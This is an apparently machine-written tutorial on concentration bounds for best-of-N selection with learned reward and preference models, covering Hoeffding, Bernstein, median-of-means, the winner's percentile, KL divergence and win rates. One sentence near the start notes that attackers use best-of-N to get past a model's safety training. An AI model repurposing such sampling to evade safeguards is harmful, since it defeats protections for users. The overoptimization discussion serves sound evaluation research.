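# Concentration bounds for best-of-N selection against learned preference models

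## Best-of-N sampling and what is random in it

Best-of-N sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without training it further. The model writes N responses to the same prompt, a second model gives each response a score, and the user receives only the response with the highest score. Developers also use the method to produce outputs for fine-tuning the next model, and attackers use it to get past a model's safety training. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) describe both uses in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*.

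Best-of-N is awkward to analyze because concentration bounds, the standard tools for finite samples, mostly describe averages, while the method selects the response with the highest score. As N grows, the average of the N scores stabilizes, but the highest score keeps rising, and the response that received it becomes less like a typical sample.

### The procedure on one prompt

Fix a prompt x. The reference model, written π_ref, is the language model that writes the candidates. Formally it assigns to each prompt a probability distribution over responses. The procedure has three steps, which Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, set out as an algorithm:

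1. Draw y₁, …, y_N independently from π_ref(· | x).
2. Compute a learned score r̂(x, y_i) for each candidate.
3. Return the candidate with the largest score.

Independence in step 1 means that the model writes each candidate without seeing the others. The N scores are then independent draws from the prompt's score distribution. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) describes this distribution by its cumulative distribution function F_x, where F_x(s) is the probability that a new response scores s or less. F_x and N determine the mean score, the spread and the typical maximum. F_x depends on the prompt, the reference model and the scorer.

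Selection changes the output distribution. In a toy case from Beirami and colleagues, the reference model has two equally likely responses, one scoring 0 and the other 1. Best-of-N returns the worse response only if all N draws produce it, which has probability 2^(−N). At N = 64 that is about 5 in 10²⁰, compared with one half for a single draw from the reference model.

### Reward models, preference models and the link between them

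The scorer r̂ is a reward model, a learned function that assigns a number to a single response. It stands in for a true reward r*, which nobody observes. Depending on the task, r* might record whether a proof is correct, whether code passes its tests, or how helpful a chat reply is.

For open-ended tasks r̂ rarely comes from people writing down numbers. Annotators see two responses and choose one. A preference model is a learned function that matches this kind of data directly, giving the probability that response a is better than response b. The usual bridge to a reward model is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which, according to *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026), has become the default objective for training reward models on preference pairs:

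P(a beats b | x) = σ(r̂(x, a) − r̂(x, b)), with σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. To fit r̂, developers minimise the average of −log σ(r̂(x, winner) − r̂(x, loser)) over the recorded comparisons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on score differences.

The formula depends only on score differences, so adding the same constant to every score on a prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. The data therefore fix the scores on each prompt only up to a shift, as *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) makes explicit. If one response scores 2.1 on one prompt and another scores 1.4 on a different prompt, we can't tell from the raw scores which is better. Jacobson and colleagues get around this by replacing each score with its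 value under F_x, in effect its percentile among the reference model's responses to that prompt.

The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that preferences are transitive, that a single number determines them, that only the difference between two numbers matters, and that separate comparisons are independent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists these assumptions and notes that they often fail in practice. Suppose people prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, each with probability 0.6. Bradley–Terry would need a score gap of about 0.41 at every step, but the three gaps must sum to zero. No reward model can therefore reproduce these preferences, but a general preference model can. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) reports an argument by Munos and colleagues that the general pairwise function is in many cases the better choice.

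A preference model need not come from a reward model. The win rate, the probability that a selected response beats a response from a stated opponent, does not depend on Bradley–Terry either. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) defines it from pairwise preference probabilities alone. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) doubt that a numerical r* means much when the only evidence is comparisons. They keep r* in their analysis but use only how it ranks responses. Their doubt seems right for chat or creative writing, but too strict for code with a test suite, where the true reward is pass or fail.

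### Four sources of randomness

The candidates are the obvious source. Run the procedure again on the same prompt and the reference model writes 64 different responses.

The prompts are another source of randomness. A benchmark contains a finite sample of the questions users might ask, and a different sample would give a different average result.

The human comparisons used to train the scorer are also random, since other annotators or other pairs of responses would have produced a different r̂. Theory for best-of-N usually leaves this randomness out. Huang and colleagues take r̂ as given and account for its training only through the mean squared difference between r̂ and r* on responses from the reference model. The candidates must then be new responses, because if developers trained the scorer on the same responses it now ranks, the scores are no longer independent draws given the scorer.

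The last source is the judge's own noise. Many pipelines use a prompted language model as the scorer, and it can score the same response differently on each call. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of responses 50 times each at the default temperature of 1. On average, 13.6 percent of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict. The pairs were deliberately close in quality, so the figure is more of a stress test than a typical rate. Setting the temperature to zero does not remove this noise. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, reran four judges ten times on identical inputs and found flip rates on the Arena-Hard benchmark ranging from 0.13 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5–10 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The flips cluster on close calls, which matters for selection because the best two or three of 64 candidates will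 often be close in quality.

Judge noise is different from error about true quality. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) averages three scores from each judge for each response, but reports self-consistency separately from agreement with people, since a judge can repeat the same wrong score every time. Averaging repeated calls reduces the noise but does not correct a score that is consistently wrong.

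Bounds in this area differ in which of these sources they average over:

| Kind of bound | Averages over | Holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean or highest learned score on one prompt | The N candidates | Prompt and trained scorer |
| Expected true quality of the winner on one prompt | The N candidates | Prompt, trained scorer and its assumed error |
| Average result on a benchmark | The prompts, and the candidates for each prompt | Trained scorer |
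| Error of a newly trained reward model | The human comparisons | Training method |
| Stability of a judge's score | Repeated calls to the judge | Prompt, response and judge |

A larger N helps only with the first source. If the scorer favours long answers, it still favours them when N grows from 64 to 64,000. Ayyagari's leaderboard results show a similar limit when there are too few prompts. With the study's main judge, 4 to 6 of the 9 neighbouring pairs in a ranking of ten models were statistically indistinguishable. Ayyagari traced this to the limited number of prompts, so more calls to the judge would not have separated them. When a theorem holds the prompt fixed, as those of Sriraman and Block do, we can average its bound over prompts afterwards, but the bound for one prompt does not determine how many prompts an evaluation needs.

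Judge noise can also be counted as part of the randomness from sampling candidates. If the judge scores each candidate once, with fresh noise each time, the N scores are still independent draws from one distribution. Bounds on their average still hold, but the expectation now covers the noise as well. Picking the highest score, however, favors candidates whose noise happened to raise their scores. Suppose all 64 candidates deserve a score of 0.5 and the judge's scores fall uniformly between 0.4 and 0.6. The average score will be close to 0.5, but the highest will be 0.597 on average, with the entire excess due to judge noise.

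### What a concentration bound states

The running example uses one prompt, N = 64 candidates, scores in [0,1] and δ = 0.05. The scores are Bradley–Terry scores mapped to the unit interval by an increasing transformation. Raw scores restricted to that interval would differ by at most 1, so they could never express a preference probability above about 0.73. The transformation changes the mean but keeps the candidates in the same order, so the winner is the same. It has to be chosen before the candidates are drawn, because a transformation that depends on the batch, such as dividing each score by the largest, would make every score depend on all the others.

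Write A for the average of the 64 learned scores and μ for its expectation, the mean score of the reference model on this prompt. A concentration bound is a statement of the form

P(|A − μ| ≤ t) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here t is the deviation and δ the failure probability. The size of t depends on N, on δ and on what one assumes about the scores. To derive such a statement one usually starts from a tail bound, an upper limit on the probability that the gap exceeds t, sets that limit equal to δ and solves for t. The lecture chapter *Sub-Gaussian Random Variables* does this first for Gaussian variables. With standard deviation s, the chance of a gap above t is at most 2·exp(−Nt²/2s²), and therefore

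t = s·√(2·ln(2/δ)/N).

For s = 0.1, N = 64 and δ = 0.05, this gives t = 0.034. Quadrupling N would halve t. This only sketches the mechanism, because scores confined to [0,1] cannot be exactly Gaussian. Hoeffding's inequality assumes a bounded range instead.

The failure probability of 0.05 means that if one repeatedly drew batches of 64 candidates, the gap would exceed t in at most 5 percent of them in the long run. Once a batch is drawn, its gap is fixed, and the bound can't be used to tell whether that gap exceeds t. Across 1,000 prompts, up to 50 failures would be unsurprising. To have all 1,000 statements hold together with probability 0.95, the simplest method gives each a failure probability of 0.00005, which raises the Gaussian deviation from 0.034 to 0.058. The increase is modest because the deviation depends on the failure probability δ through the square root of a logarithm.

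A bound on an expectation limits the average over all batches, but a single batch can be much worse. For example, an expected true reward of 0.9 could come from a reward of 0.9 every time, or from a reward of 1 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise. Dividing the bound by δ converts it into a guarantee for a single batch, but the guarantee is much weaker. If the gap is at most 0.01 on average, the conversion shows only that it stays below 0.2 with probability at least 0.95. In Huang and colleagues' analysis, regret is an expectation of this kind, the expected shortfall in true reward against a better comparison policy.

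### Mean score, winning score, true quality

In the running example, one batch of 64 samples is relevant to three quantities, and it is easy to prove a result about one and then mistakenly claim it for another.

The mean score of the reference model, μ, is unknown, but the batch average estimates it directly. The winner's learned score, max r̂(x, y_i), is known once the batch is drawn. Before the draw, the maximum for a batch of 64 is uncertain and depends on the upper tail of F_x, about which the mean gives little information. The winner's true quality is its value under r* or, where only comparisons are meaningful, its chance of beating a fresh response from the reference model under the true ranking. Any number of learned scores cannot determine this quality without an assumption connecting r̂ to r*.

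A small example shows how much the three can differ. Suppose that for 99 responses in 100 the learned score equals the true reward and is at most 0.8. The remaining response in 100 has a flaw that earns it a learned score of 1, though its true reward is 0. On average over the reference model's responses, the learned score is too high by only 0.01, so an evaluator who looked at means would call the scorer accurate. But a batch of 64 contains at least one flawed response with probability 1 − 0.99⁶⁴ = 0.47, and whenever it does, best-of-64 returns a flawed response. At N = 256 the probability is 0.92. This is a simple case of what researchers call overoptimization, in which true quality falls as N grows while the winning score keeps rising. The concentration bound still holds, since the average of the learned scores is as close to μ as the bound guarantees. For problems with checkable answers,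 *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats the outcome as a competition between the upper tails of the learned scores for correct and incorrect responses.

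## How far the average score of N samples lies from its expectation

Of the mean score, the winning score and the winner's true quality, the mean is the easiest to pin down from N samples. Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap between the batch average A and its expectation μ using only the width R of the interval that contains all the scores. For N independent candidates and a scorer fixed before anyone draws them,

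P(|A − μ| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−2Nt²/R²).

The shape of the score distribution does not enter, so the same bound covers every prompt and every reference model.

### Hoeffding's inequality

Rakhlin (2024), in *Mathematical Statistics*, proves the inequality with exponential moments. Write X_i for the score of candidate i and take any λ > 0. The average exceeds μ by at least t exactly when exp(λ·Σ(X_i − μ)) is at least exp(λNt). By Markov's inequality, a non-negative variable reaches a level c with probability at most its mean divided by c, so

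P(A − μ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−λNt) · E[exp(λ·Σ(X_i − μ))].

Because the candidates' scores are independent, the expectation on the right is a product of N expectations, one per candidate. By Hoeffding's lemma, each factor is at most exp(λ²R²/8). The lemma follows from treating the logarithm of E[exp(λ(X − μ))] as a function of λ. Its value and slope are zero at λ = 0, and its second derivative is always the variance of the score under some reweighted distribution on the same interval. Since the interval has width R, this variance is at most R²/4, which it reaches when half the probability sits at each end. A Taylor expansion then bounds the logarithm by λ²R²/8. Multiplying the N factors gives a total exponent of −λNt + Nλ²R²/8, which has its minimum, −2Nt²/R², at λ = 4t/R². The same argument applies to the lower tail, so the bound for deviations in either direction is twice as large.

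Setting the right-hand side of the inequality equal to δ and solving for t gives

t = R·√(ln(2/δ)/(2N)).

In the running example, with R = 1 and δ = 0.05, the deviation is 0.170 at N = 64 and 0.042 at N = 1,024. Reducing it to 0.01 takes about 18,400 samples. If only one direction matters, ln(1/δ) replaces ln(2/δ) and the deviation at N = 64 drops to 0.153. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) uses this one-sided form, as an alternative to Student's t-test, to check a newly trained model against a safety constraint.

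The inequality can be uninformative for small batches. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) applies it to a training method that uses the average reward of a few responses as a baseline. With 8 responses and rewards in [0,1], the upper limit on the probability that the average differs from its expectation by more than 0.2 is 1.05, and any probability is already at most 1.

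The bound on the deviation depends on the score range R as well as on N. Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, notes that the sample size needed for a fixed absolute error grows with R². Raw Bradley–Terry scores have no natural range. If we clip them to the interval from −5 to 5, the bound at N = 64 becomes 1.70, but it then applies to the mean of the clipped scores, which may differ from the mean of the original ones. If the error is instead measured as a fraction of the range, the required sample size does not depend on R. Li calculates that 738 samples are enough for an error of 5 percent of the range at 95 percent confidence.

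### When the scores vary little

Hoeffding's inequality has to allow for a reference model whose responses score 0 half the time and 1 the other half. Most prompts produce much less spread than that, and Bernstein's inequality takes advantage of it. If the scores have variance σ² and never lie further than B from their mean, then

P(|A − μ| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−(Nt²/2)/(σ² + Bt/3)).

A simple inversion gives the deviation

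t = √(2σ²·ln(2/δ)/N) + 2B·ln(2/δ)/(3N).

With σ² = 0.01 and B = 1, the two terms at N = 64 are 0.034 and 0.038, totaling 0.072. Rakhlin also states a sharper version that halves the second term. This reduces the total to 0.053, less than a third of Hoeffding's 0.170. With the sharper version, an error of 0.01 requires about 970 samples, compared with 18,400 under Hoeffding's bound.

The sharper version improves on Hoeffding's bound only when the variance is below about 0.197. At the maximum possible variance of 0.25, it gives 0.189, slightly worse than Hoeffding's.

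Bernstein's inequality also needs an upper limit on σ² that does not come from the batch. Suppose one response in 100 scores 1 and the rest score 0. The true variance is about 0.01, but 53 percent of batches of 64 contain no response that scores 1, so their sample variance is zero. Using that zero for σ² would remove the formula's first term in exactly the batches that missed the high-scoring responses. Some versions of the inequality use the sample variance, but they have a larger second term.

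For pass-or-fail scores, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, so the variance is low when the pass rate is low. Rakhlin uses this to show that if all N samples fail, then p is at most 4·ln(1/δ)/N with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, if all 1,024 candidates fail a test suite, this bounds the reference model's pass rate below about 0.012 at δ = 0.05, while one-sided Hoeffding bounds it only below 0.038.

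### Scores without a fixed range

Scores do not need to be bounded if they are sub-Gaussian. A score X with mean μ is sub-Gaussian with parameter s if E[exp(λ(X − μ))] ≤ exp(s²λ²/2) for every λ. Replacing R²/4 with s² in the proof of Hoeffding's inequality gives the same deviation as for Gaussian scores, s·√(2·ln(2/δ)/N).

The value of s has to cover the tails of the score, so the standard deviation can be too small. For the score that equals 1 once in 100 responses and 0 otherwise, the standard deviation is 0.1, while the smallest valid s is about 0.33. With that s, the sub-Gaussian deviation is 0.11, about twice the Bernstein deviation for the same score.

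How fast the tails of real reward models fall is an empirical question. If we know only that the variance is finite, Chebyshev's inequality gives a deviation of σ/√(Nδ). At N = 64 and δ = 0.05 that is 0.56σ, or 0.056 for σ = 0.1, which is almost as tight as the Bernstein bound and requires weaker assumptions. Chebyshev's bound is much looser when δ is small. At δ = 0.00005 it gives a deviation of 17.7σ, compared with 0.58σ for a sub-Gaussian score with s = σ.

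Lugosi and Mendelson (2019) report in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* that Chebyshev's inequality is essentially the best possible bound for the ordinary average when only finite variance is assumed. Catoni's example shows why. It uses a variable that almost always equals 0 and very rarely equals plus or minus Nt, so one rare draw moves the average of N samples by t.

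The median-of-means estimator gets around the problem by replacing the average. It splits the N scores into k blocks of m, averages each block and returns the median of the k averages. By Chebyshev, each block average lies within 2σ/√m of μ with probability at least 3/4. The median can miss by more than that only if at least half the blocks do, which has probability at most exp(−k/8). Choosing k = 8·ln(1/δ), rounded up, gives a deviation of

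σ·√(32·ln(1/δ)/N).

The median-of-means bound depends logarithmically on δ, as for Gaussian scores, but its constant is large. In the running example, the formula requires 24 blocks of only two or three scores each and gives a bound of 1.22σ, more than twice Chebyshev's. By these formulas, median-of-means gives the tighter bound only when δ is below about 0.006. At N = 1,024 and δ = 0.00005, its bound is 0.56σ, compared with 4.4σ for Chebyshev.

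| Bound | Assumption on the scores | Rate in N | Dependence on δ | t at N = 64, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Range R | 1/√N | √ln(2/δ) | 0.170 for R = 1 |
| Bernstein | Variance σ², distance from mean at most B | 1/√N, plus a term in 1/N | √ln(2/δ), plus a term in ln(2/δ) | 0.072 (sharper form 0.053) for σ = 0.1, B = 1 |
| Sub-Gaussian | Exponential moments with parameter s | 1/√N | √ln(2/δ) | 0.034 for s = 0.1 |
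| Chebyshev | Finite variance σ² | 1/√N | 1/√δ | 0.056 for σ = 0.1 |
| Median-of-means | Finite variance σ² | 1/√N | √ln(1/δ) | 0.122 for σ = 0.1 |

No estimator can do much better across all distributions with finite variance. Lugosi and Mendelson prove that for any estimator there is a distribution on which the error exceeds σ·√(ln(1/δ)/N) with probability at least δ. In the running example, this lower bound is 0.22σ. If the variance is infinite but the moment of order 1 + α is finite for some α between 0 and 1, the error of median-of-means falls more slowly, as N^(−α/(1+α)). For α = 0.5 that is N^(−1/3), so quadrupling N cuts the error by 37 percent instead of 50 percent.

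### From one prompt to many

By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Dividing δ equally among 1,000 prompts therefore makes all their bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. For Hoeffding's inequality at N = 64, this raises the deviation from 0.170 to 0.288, and returning to 0.170 takes 184 samples per prompt. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) makes the same correction to get simultaneous error bars at many points in an agent's run. The samples within each batch must be independent, but the prompts need not be.

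More often an evaluator wants a single number, the mean score over all the prompts that users might send. Then the number of prompts matters more than N. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the variance of one score into the variance between prompts of their mean scores, V_b, and the average variance among responses to the same prompt, V_w. With M independent prompts and N candidates for each, the overall average has variance

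V_b/M + V_w/(MN).

Increasing N, the number of candidates per prompt, reduces only the variance that comes from differences between responses to the same prompt. Suppose the mean scores of prompts have standard deviation 0.2 and the scores of responses to one prompt have standard deviation 0.1. With 100 prompts, the standard error is 0.0224 for one candidate per prompt and 0.0200 for either 64 or a million. Doubling the prompts to 200, with one candidate each, reduces it to 0.0158.

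It is easy to make the same mistake with Hoeffding's inequality. If an evaluator counts 100 prompts with 64 candidates each as 6,400 independent scores, the formula gives a bound of 0.017, which is smaller than one standard error. The valid approach is to treat each prompt's average as one draw, which gives 0.136 for any N. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses a safety evaluation in which the developer sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and flagged 4 prompts. The independent units are the 328 prompts, so the exact 95 percent interval for the rate of flagged prompts runs from 0.33 to 3.09 percent, and having 1,640 responses does not narrow it.

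Prompts may not be independent either. Many benchmarks take their problems from 2 to 10 sources, such as a few competitions. With so few sources, the usual corrections for grouped data understate the error, according to *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026). With a single source per category, an evaluator cannot estimate from the data how much sources differ and has to take that variance from earlier results.

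Some errors do not shrink with more prompts or more candidates. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) includes errors from the choice of model, temperature and scoring method among these. Measuring them requires comparing results across different choices.

### When the assumptions fail

To save compute, a developer might generate 64 candidates from 8 randomly sampled openings, with 8 continuations of each. Candidates that share an opening tend to get similar scores. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives the standard correction, the design effect 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the group size and ρ is the correlation within a group. For m = 8 and ρ = 0.5 the design effect is 4.5, so 64 candidates carry about as much information as 14 independent ones. Hoeffding's formula with N = 14 gives a deviation of 0.36, but this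 is a rule of thumb, because the design effect corrects only the variance. A rigorous bound treats the 8 group averages as the independent draws and gives 0.48. If all the candidates continue a single sampled opening, increasing N cannot guarantee that their average is close to μ. For example, if half of all openings lead to a score of 0.3 and half to 0.7, the batch average is always 0.2 away from μ = 0.5. An opening that the developer writes in advance doesn't cause this problem, because it is part of the prompt.

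Removing duplicates invalidates the bound in a different way. Suppose the reference model gives one stock answer 90 percent of the time, with a score of 0.8, and otherwise gives a unique answer that scores 0.2. The expected score μ is therefore 0.74. A typical batch of 64 contains six or seven unique answers, so keeping only one copy of the stock answer lowers the average to about 0.28. Removing duplicates doesn't affect best-of-N, since the highest score always remains. Replacing them with new draws does, because the procedure then uses more than 64 samples.

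Stopping early also biases the average. Suppose a scorer is pass-or-fail, the reference model passes 10 percent of the time, and sampling stops at the first pass. The average score is then 1 divided by the number of draws, and its expectation is 0.256, more than two and a half times the true rate. Hoeffding's inequality does not cover this case because it assumes that N does not depend on the scores. The simplest fix is a union bound over every possible stopping point from 1 to 64. The bound on the deviation is then 0.248 for a run that uses all 64 draws and 0.70 for one that stops after 8.

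Sample sizes that depend on earlier results are common in training too. *3SPO* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains agents with a rule that sets the number of new attempts from a situation by the past success rate there. Situations where the agent has usually succeeded get fewer attempts, so an early estimate that is too high by chance may go uncorrected for a long time. A bound that assumes the number of attempts was fixed in advance does not apply to such an estimate.

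The last assumption is that the scorer is fixed before the candidates are sampled. Suppose developers retrain the scorer on the 64 candidates and then average its scores on the same 64. In the extreme case, it learns to give 1 to those responses and 0 to everything else. If the reference model rarely repeats itself, the batch average is 1 while μ is close to 0, and increasing N does not close the gap. Hoeffding's inequality still holds for each scorer fixed in advance, but here the choice of scorer depends on the batch.

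Using fresh candidates solves this problem. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) does the same in control theory. It chooses the parameters of a safety certificate from one dataset and applies Hoeffding's inequality to a second dataset that was not used to choose them. When fresh samples are not available, the bound has to hold for every scorer that training could have produced. At N = 64, a union bound over 1,000 saved versions of the scorer gives 0.288, the same as for 1,000 prompts, and a union bound over a million versions gives 0.370.

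Training a neural network selects from an infinite class of functions, so theorists measure the richness of the class instead of counting its members. In *Uniform Mean Estimation for Heavy-Tailed Distributions via Median-of-Means*, Høgsgaard and Paudice (2025) use such a measure to prove an error bound that holds for all functions in a class at once, even when their variance is infinite. The bound is useful for showing how fast the error shrinks as the number of samples grows, but its constants are large. With a variance of 0.01 and a target error of 0.1, the theorem requires more than 700 million samples.

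### The winner is not fixed in advance

The candidate at any position chosen before the draw, such as the 17th, has expected score μ, and all the bounds on the average depend on this. The winner's position depends on the scores, so its expected score can be higher than μ. For N = 64 and scores uniform on [0,1], the 17th candidate's score averages 0.5 over many batches, while the winner's averages 0.985. The batch average stays within 0.170 of 0.5 at least 95 percent of the time.

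A union bound can extend some bounds for a single candidate to the winner. Suppose a noisy judge scores each of 64 candidates 100 times on a scale from 0 to 1. For any one candidate, the average score lies within 0.136 of its long-run value with probability at least 0.95. With the same probability, all 64 averages, including the winner's, lie within 0.198 of their long-run values. The argument works because the judge's scores are random once the response is given. It does not extend to the difference between r̂ and r*, which is fixed for each response.

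A good estimate of μ also does not show that N is large enough to find a good response. Sriraman and Block construct cases in which a comparison policy makes some responses M times more likely than the reference model does. Even with a perfect scorer, any method that only draws and scores candidates needs roughly M of them to come close to that policy. With M = 10,000, most batches of 64 would contain none of those responses, but at least 95 percent of batches would still have an average score within 0.170 of μ.

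## How large the winning score is and how it is estimated

Bounds on the average need an assumption about the scores, such as a range or a variance. The winner's rank needs only independent candidates. Suppose first that the scores have a continuous distribution, so that ties never occur. A candidate's percentile among the reference model's responses, F_x(r̂(x, y_i)), is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the shape of F_x. The winner's percentile is the largest of N such numbers. It is at most q only if all N of them are, which has probability q^N. Setting q^N equal to δ shows that with probability 1 − δ the winner's percentile is at least

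δ^(1/N).

In the running example, the guaranteed percentile is 0.05^(1/64) = 0.954. In 95 percent of batches, the winner outscores at least 95.4 percent of the responses the reference model would write to the prompt. The gap between the guaranteed percentile and 1 is at most ln(1/δ)/N, so it shrinks in proportion to 1/N, while the bounds on the average shrink as 1/√N. Placing the winner in the top 1 percent with the same confidence takes 299 candidates, and the top 0.1 percent takes 2,995. If the guarantee must hold for 1,000 prompts at once, the union bound lowers the percentile at N = 64 to 0.857.

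The full distribution is also known. The j-th smallest of k uniform numbers follows a Beta(j, k + 1 − j) distribution, which *Order-Grad* (Parmas, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses to train models on objectives built from sorted rewards. The winner is the largest of N, so it follows Beta(N, 1), with density N·q^(N−1) and mean N/(N+1), or 0.985 at N = 64.

When scores can tie, at least 95.4 percent of responses still score no higher than the winner, but many may score the same. For example, if half of all responses pass a test suite, the winner almost certainly passes, but it scores higher than only the half that fail.

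A high percentile doesn't always mean a high score. If the scores on one prompt are uniform between 0 and 1, the 95.4th percentile is a score of 0.954. If they are uniform between 0.4 and 0.6, the same percentile is a score of 0.591, less than 0.1 above the mean. We need an assumption about the upper tail to say anything about the size of the winning score.

### An upper limit on the winning score

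Suppose the scores are sub-Gaussian with parameter s, and write X_i for the score of candidate i. For any λ > 0,

exp(λ·E[max X_i − μ]) ≤ E[exp(λ·(max X_i − μ))] ≤ Σ E[exp(λ(X_i − μ))] ≤ N·exp(s²λ²/2).

The first step is Jensen's inequality. The second holds because the largest of N positive terms is at most their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives E[max X_i] ≤ μ + ln(N)/λ + s²λ/2, and the right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2·ln N)/s. Therefore

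E[max X_i] ≤ μ + s·√(2·ln N).

For Gaussian scores, s equals the standard deviation σ, and at N = 64 the bound on the expected maximum is 2.88σ above the mean μ. The average of the same 64 scores has a standard error of σ/8. With σ = 0.1, the average typically lies about 0.01 from μ, while the expected maximum may be as much as 0.288 above it. The exact expected maximum of 64 Gaussian scores is about 2.34σ above the mean, so the bound is too high by roughly a quarter. For a single batch, the maximum stays below μ + s·√(2·ln(N/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ. With N = 64 and δ = 0.05, this threshold is 3.78s above the mean.

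The derivation does not assume that the candidates are independent, so the bound also holds for 64 candidates that continue 8 shared openings, where Hoeffding's bound on the average fails. However, the bound gives no information about a score known only to lie in [0,1]. The smallest s that covers every such score is 0.5, so the limit at N = 64 is μ + 1.44, which is above the highest possible score.

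The limit grows slowly with N. A 64-fold increase in N, from 64 to 4,096, raises the limit only from 2.88s to 4.08s. The maximum can grow much faster when the scores have heavier tails.

When a noisy judge scores equally good candidates, as in the earlier example, the winner's score is too high by chance. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. With 64 candidates and Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, the excess averages 0.234. If the judge scores the winner again, the new score has no excess on average. Averaging 16 judge calls per candidate before selecting reduces the average excess to 0.059, but it falls only as one over the square root of the number of calls.

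Candidates usually do differ in the scores they deserve. Suppose these deserved scores are also Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 0.1, equal to that of the noise. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of 0.141, and the winning score is on average 0.331 above the mean. Only half of that, 0.166, is a real gain. Without noise, the real gain would be 0.234, so the noise makes the selection worse as well as making the winning score overstate the gain.

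### How far selection moves the output distribution

Best-of-N can make a response at most N times as likely as the reference model does. It can return a response y to prompt x only if at least one of the N draws produced y, and by the union bound the probability of that is at most N·π_ref(y | x). This holds for any scorer and any way of breaking ties, and it extends to sets of responses. If the reference model writes a certain kind of response with probability 1 in 10,000, best-of-64 returns one with probability at most 64 in 10,000. The reward model's average squared error is likewise at most N times as large on best-of-N responses as on responses drawn from the reference model.

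The exact ratio depends only on the response's rank. Let F be the probability that a fresh response scores no higher than y, and F⁻ the probability that it scores strictly lower. If distinct responses have distinct scores, then best-of-N returns y with probability F^N − (F⁻)^N, as Beirami and colleagues show. This is the probability that all N draws score no higher than y, minus the probability that they all score lower. Since F − F⁻ equals π_ref(y | x), the density ratio is

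(F^N − (F⁻)^N)/(F − F⁻).

This fraction expands to a sum of N terms, each between 0 and 1, so it is again at most N. For a response that the reference model rarely writes, F and F⁻ are both close to its percentile q, and the ratio is close to N·q^(N−1). At N = 64, selection makes a response at the 99th percentile about 34 times as likely and one at the 90th percentile about one-twelfth as likely. The ratio equals 1 near the 93.6th percentile. Selection can raise the probability of a common response by a much smaller factor. If the highest-scoring response already has probability 0.3, its ratio cannot exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

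The usual summary of how far a policy has moved is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the density ratio over the responses that the new policy produces. Since the ratio is at most N, the divergence is at most ln N, which is 4.16 at N = 64. Averaging the logarithm of N·q^(N−1) over the winner's percentile gives a sharper value. The mean of ln q under Beta(N, 1) is −1/N, so the result is

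ln N − (N − 1)/N,

or 3.17 at N = 64.

Beirami and colleagues prove that this expression, which many papers had used as the exact divergence, is only an upper bound, because a language model's responses are discrete. We can think of the reference model as drawing a uniform number and looking up the response whose interval contains it, with the responses arranged in order of score. Best-of-N draws N such numbers and looks up the response for the largest. The expression is the exact divergence between the distribution of the largest number and that of a single draw. Looking up the response discards information, which can't increase the divergence. In their example with two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases.

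The correction matters mostly for short answers. If no response has probability above p, the formula is too high by at most 2N(N − 1)p. For N = 64 and p = 10⁻⁶, this bound is 0.008, and the probability of a long chat reply is usually far below 10⁻⁶. But if the top response has substantial probability, the error grows with the logarithm of N. In experiments with Gemma 9B on a few prompts from the Alpaca instruction set, the formula was loose by about 20 samples for questions such as "What is the capital of France?"

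Beirami and colleagues also propose an estimate that uses the winner's probability under the reference model. For a winner with probability 0.3 at N = 64, it gives 1.20 instead of 3.17. They conjecture, but have not proved, that the estimate's expectation is never below the true divergence. The conjecture held in tens of thousands of random numerical trials. Computing the estimate requires response probabilities, which many commercial interfaces do not provide.

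The win rate has an even simpler limit. Draw N + 1 responses, give N of them to best-of-N and keep the last as the opponent. Without ties, each of the N + 1 is equally likely to be the best, so best-of-N wins with probability

N/(N + 1).

This figure equals the winner's mean percentile. In general it is an upper bound on the win rate, because ties count as half a win and can only lower the rate. In the example with two responses, the win rate approaches 0.75 instead of 1, because the opponent ties half the time. The calculation uses the learned score to decide wins, so a win rate of 0.985 at N = 64 does not mean people would prefer the selected response 98.5 percent of the time.

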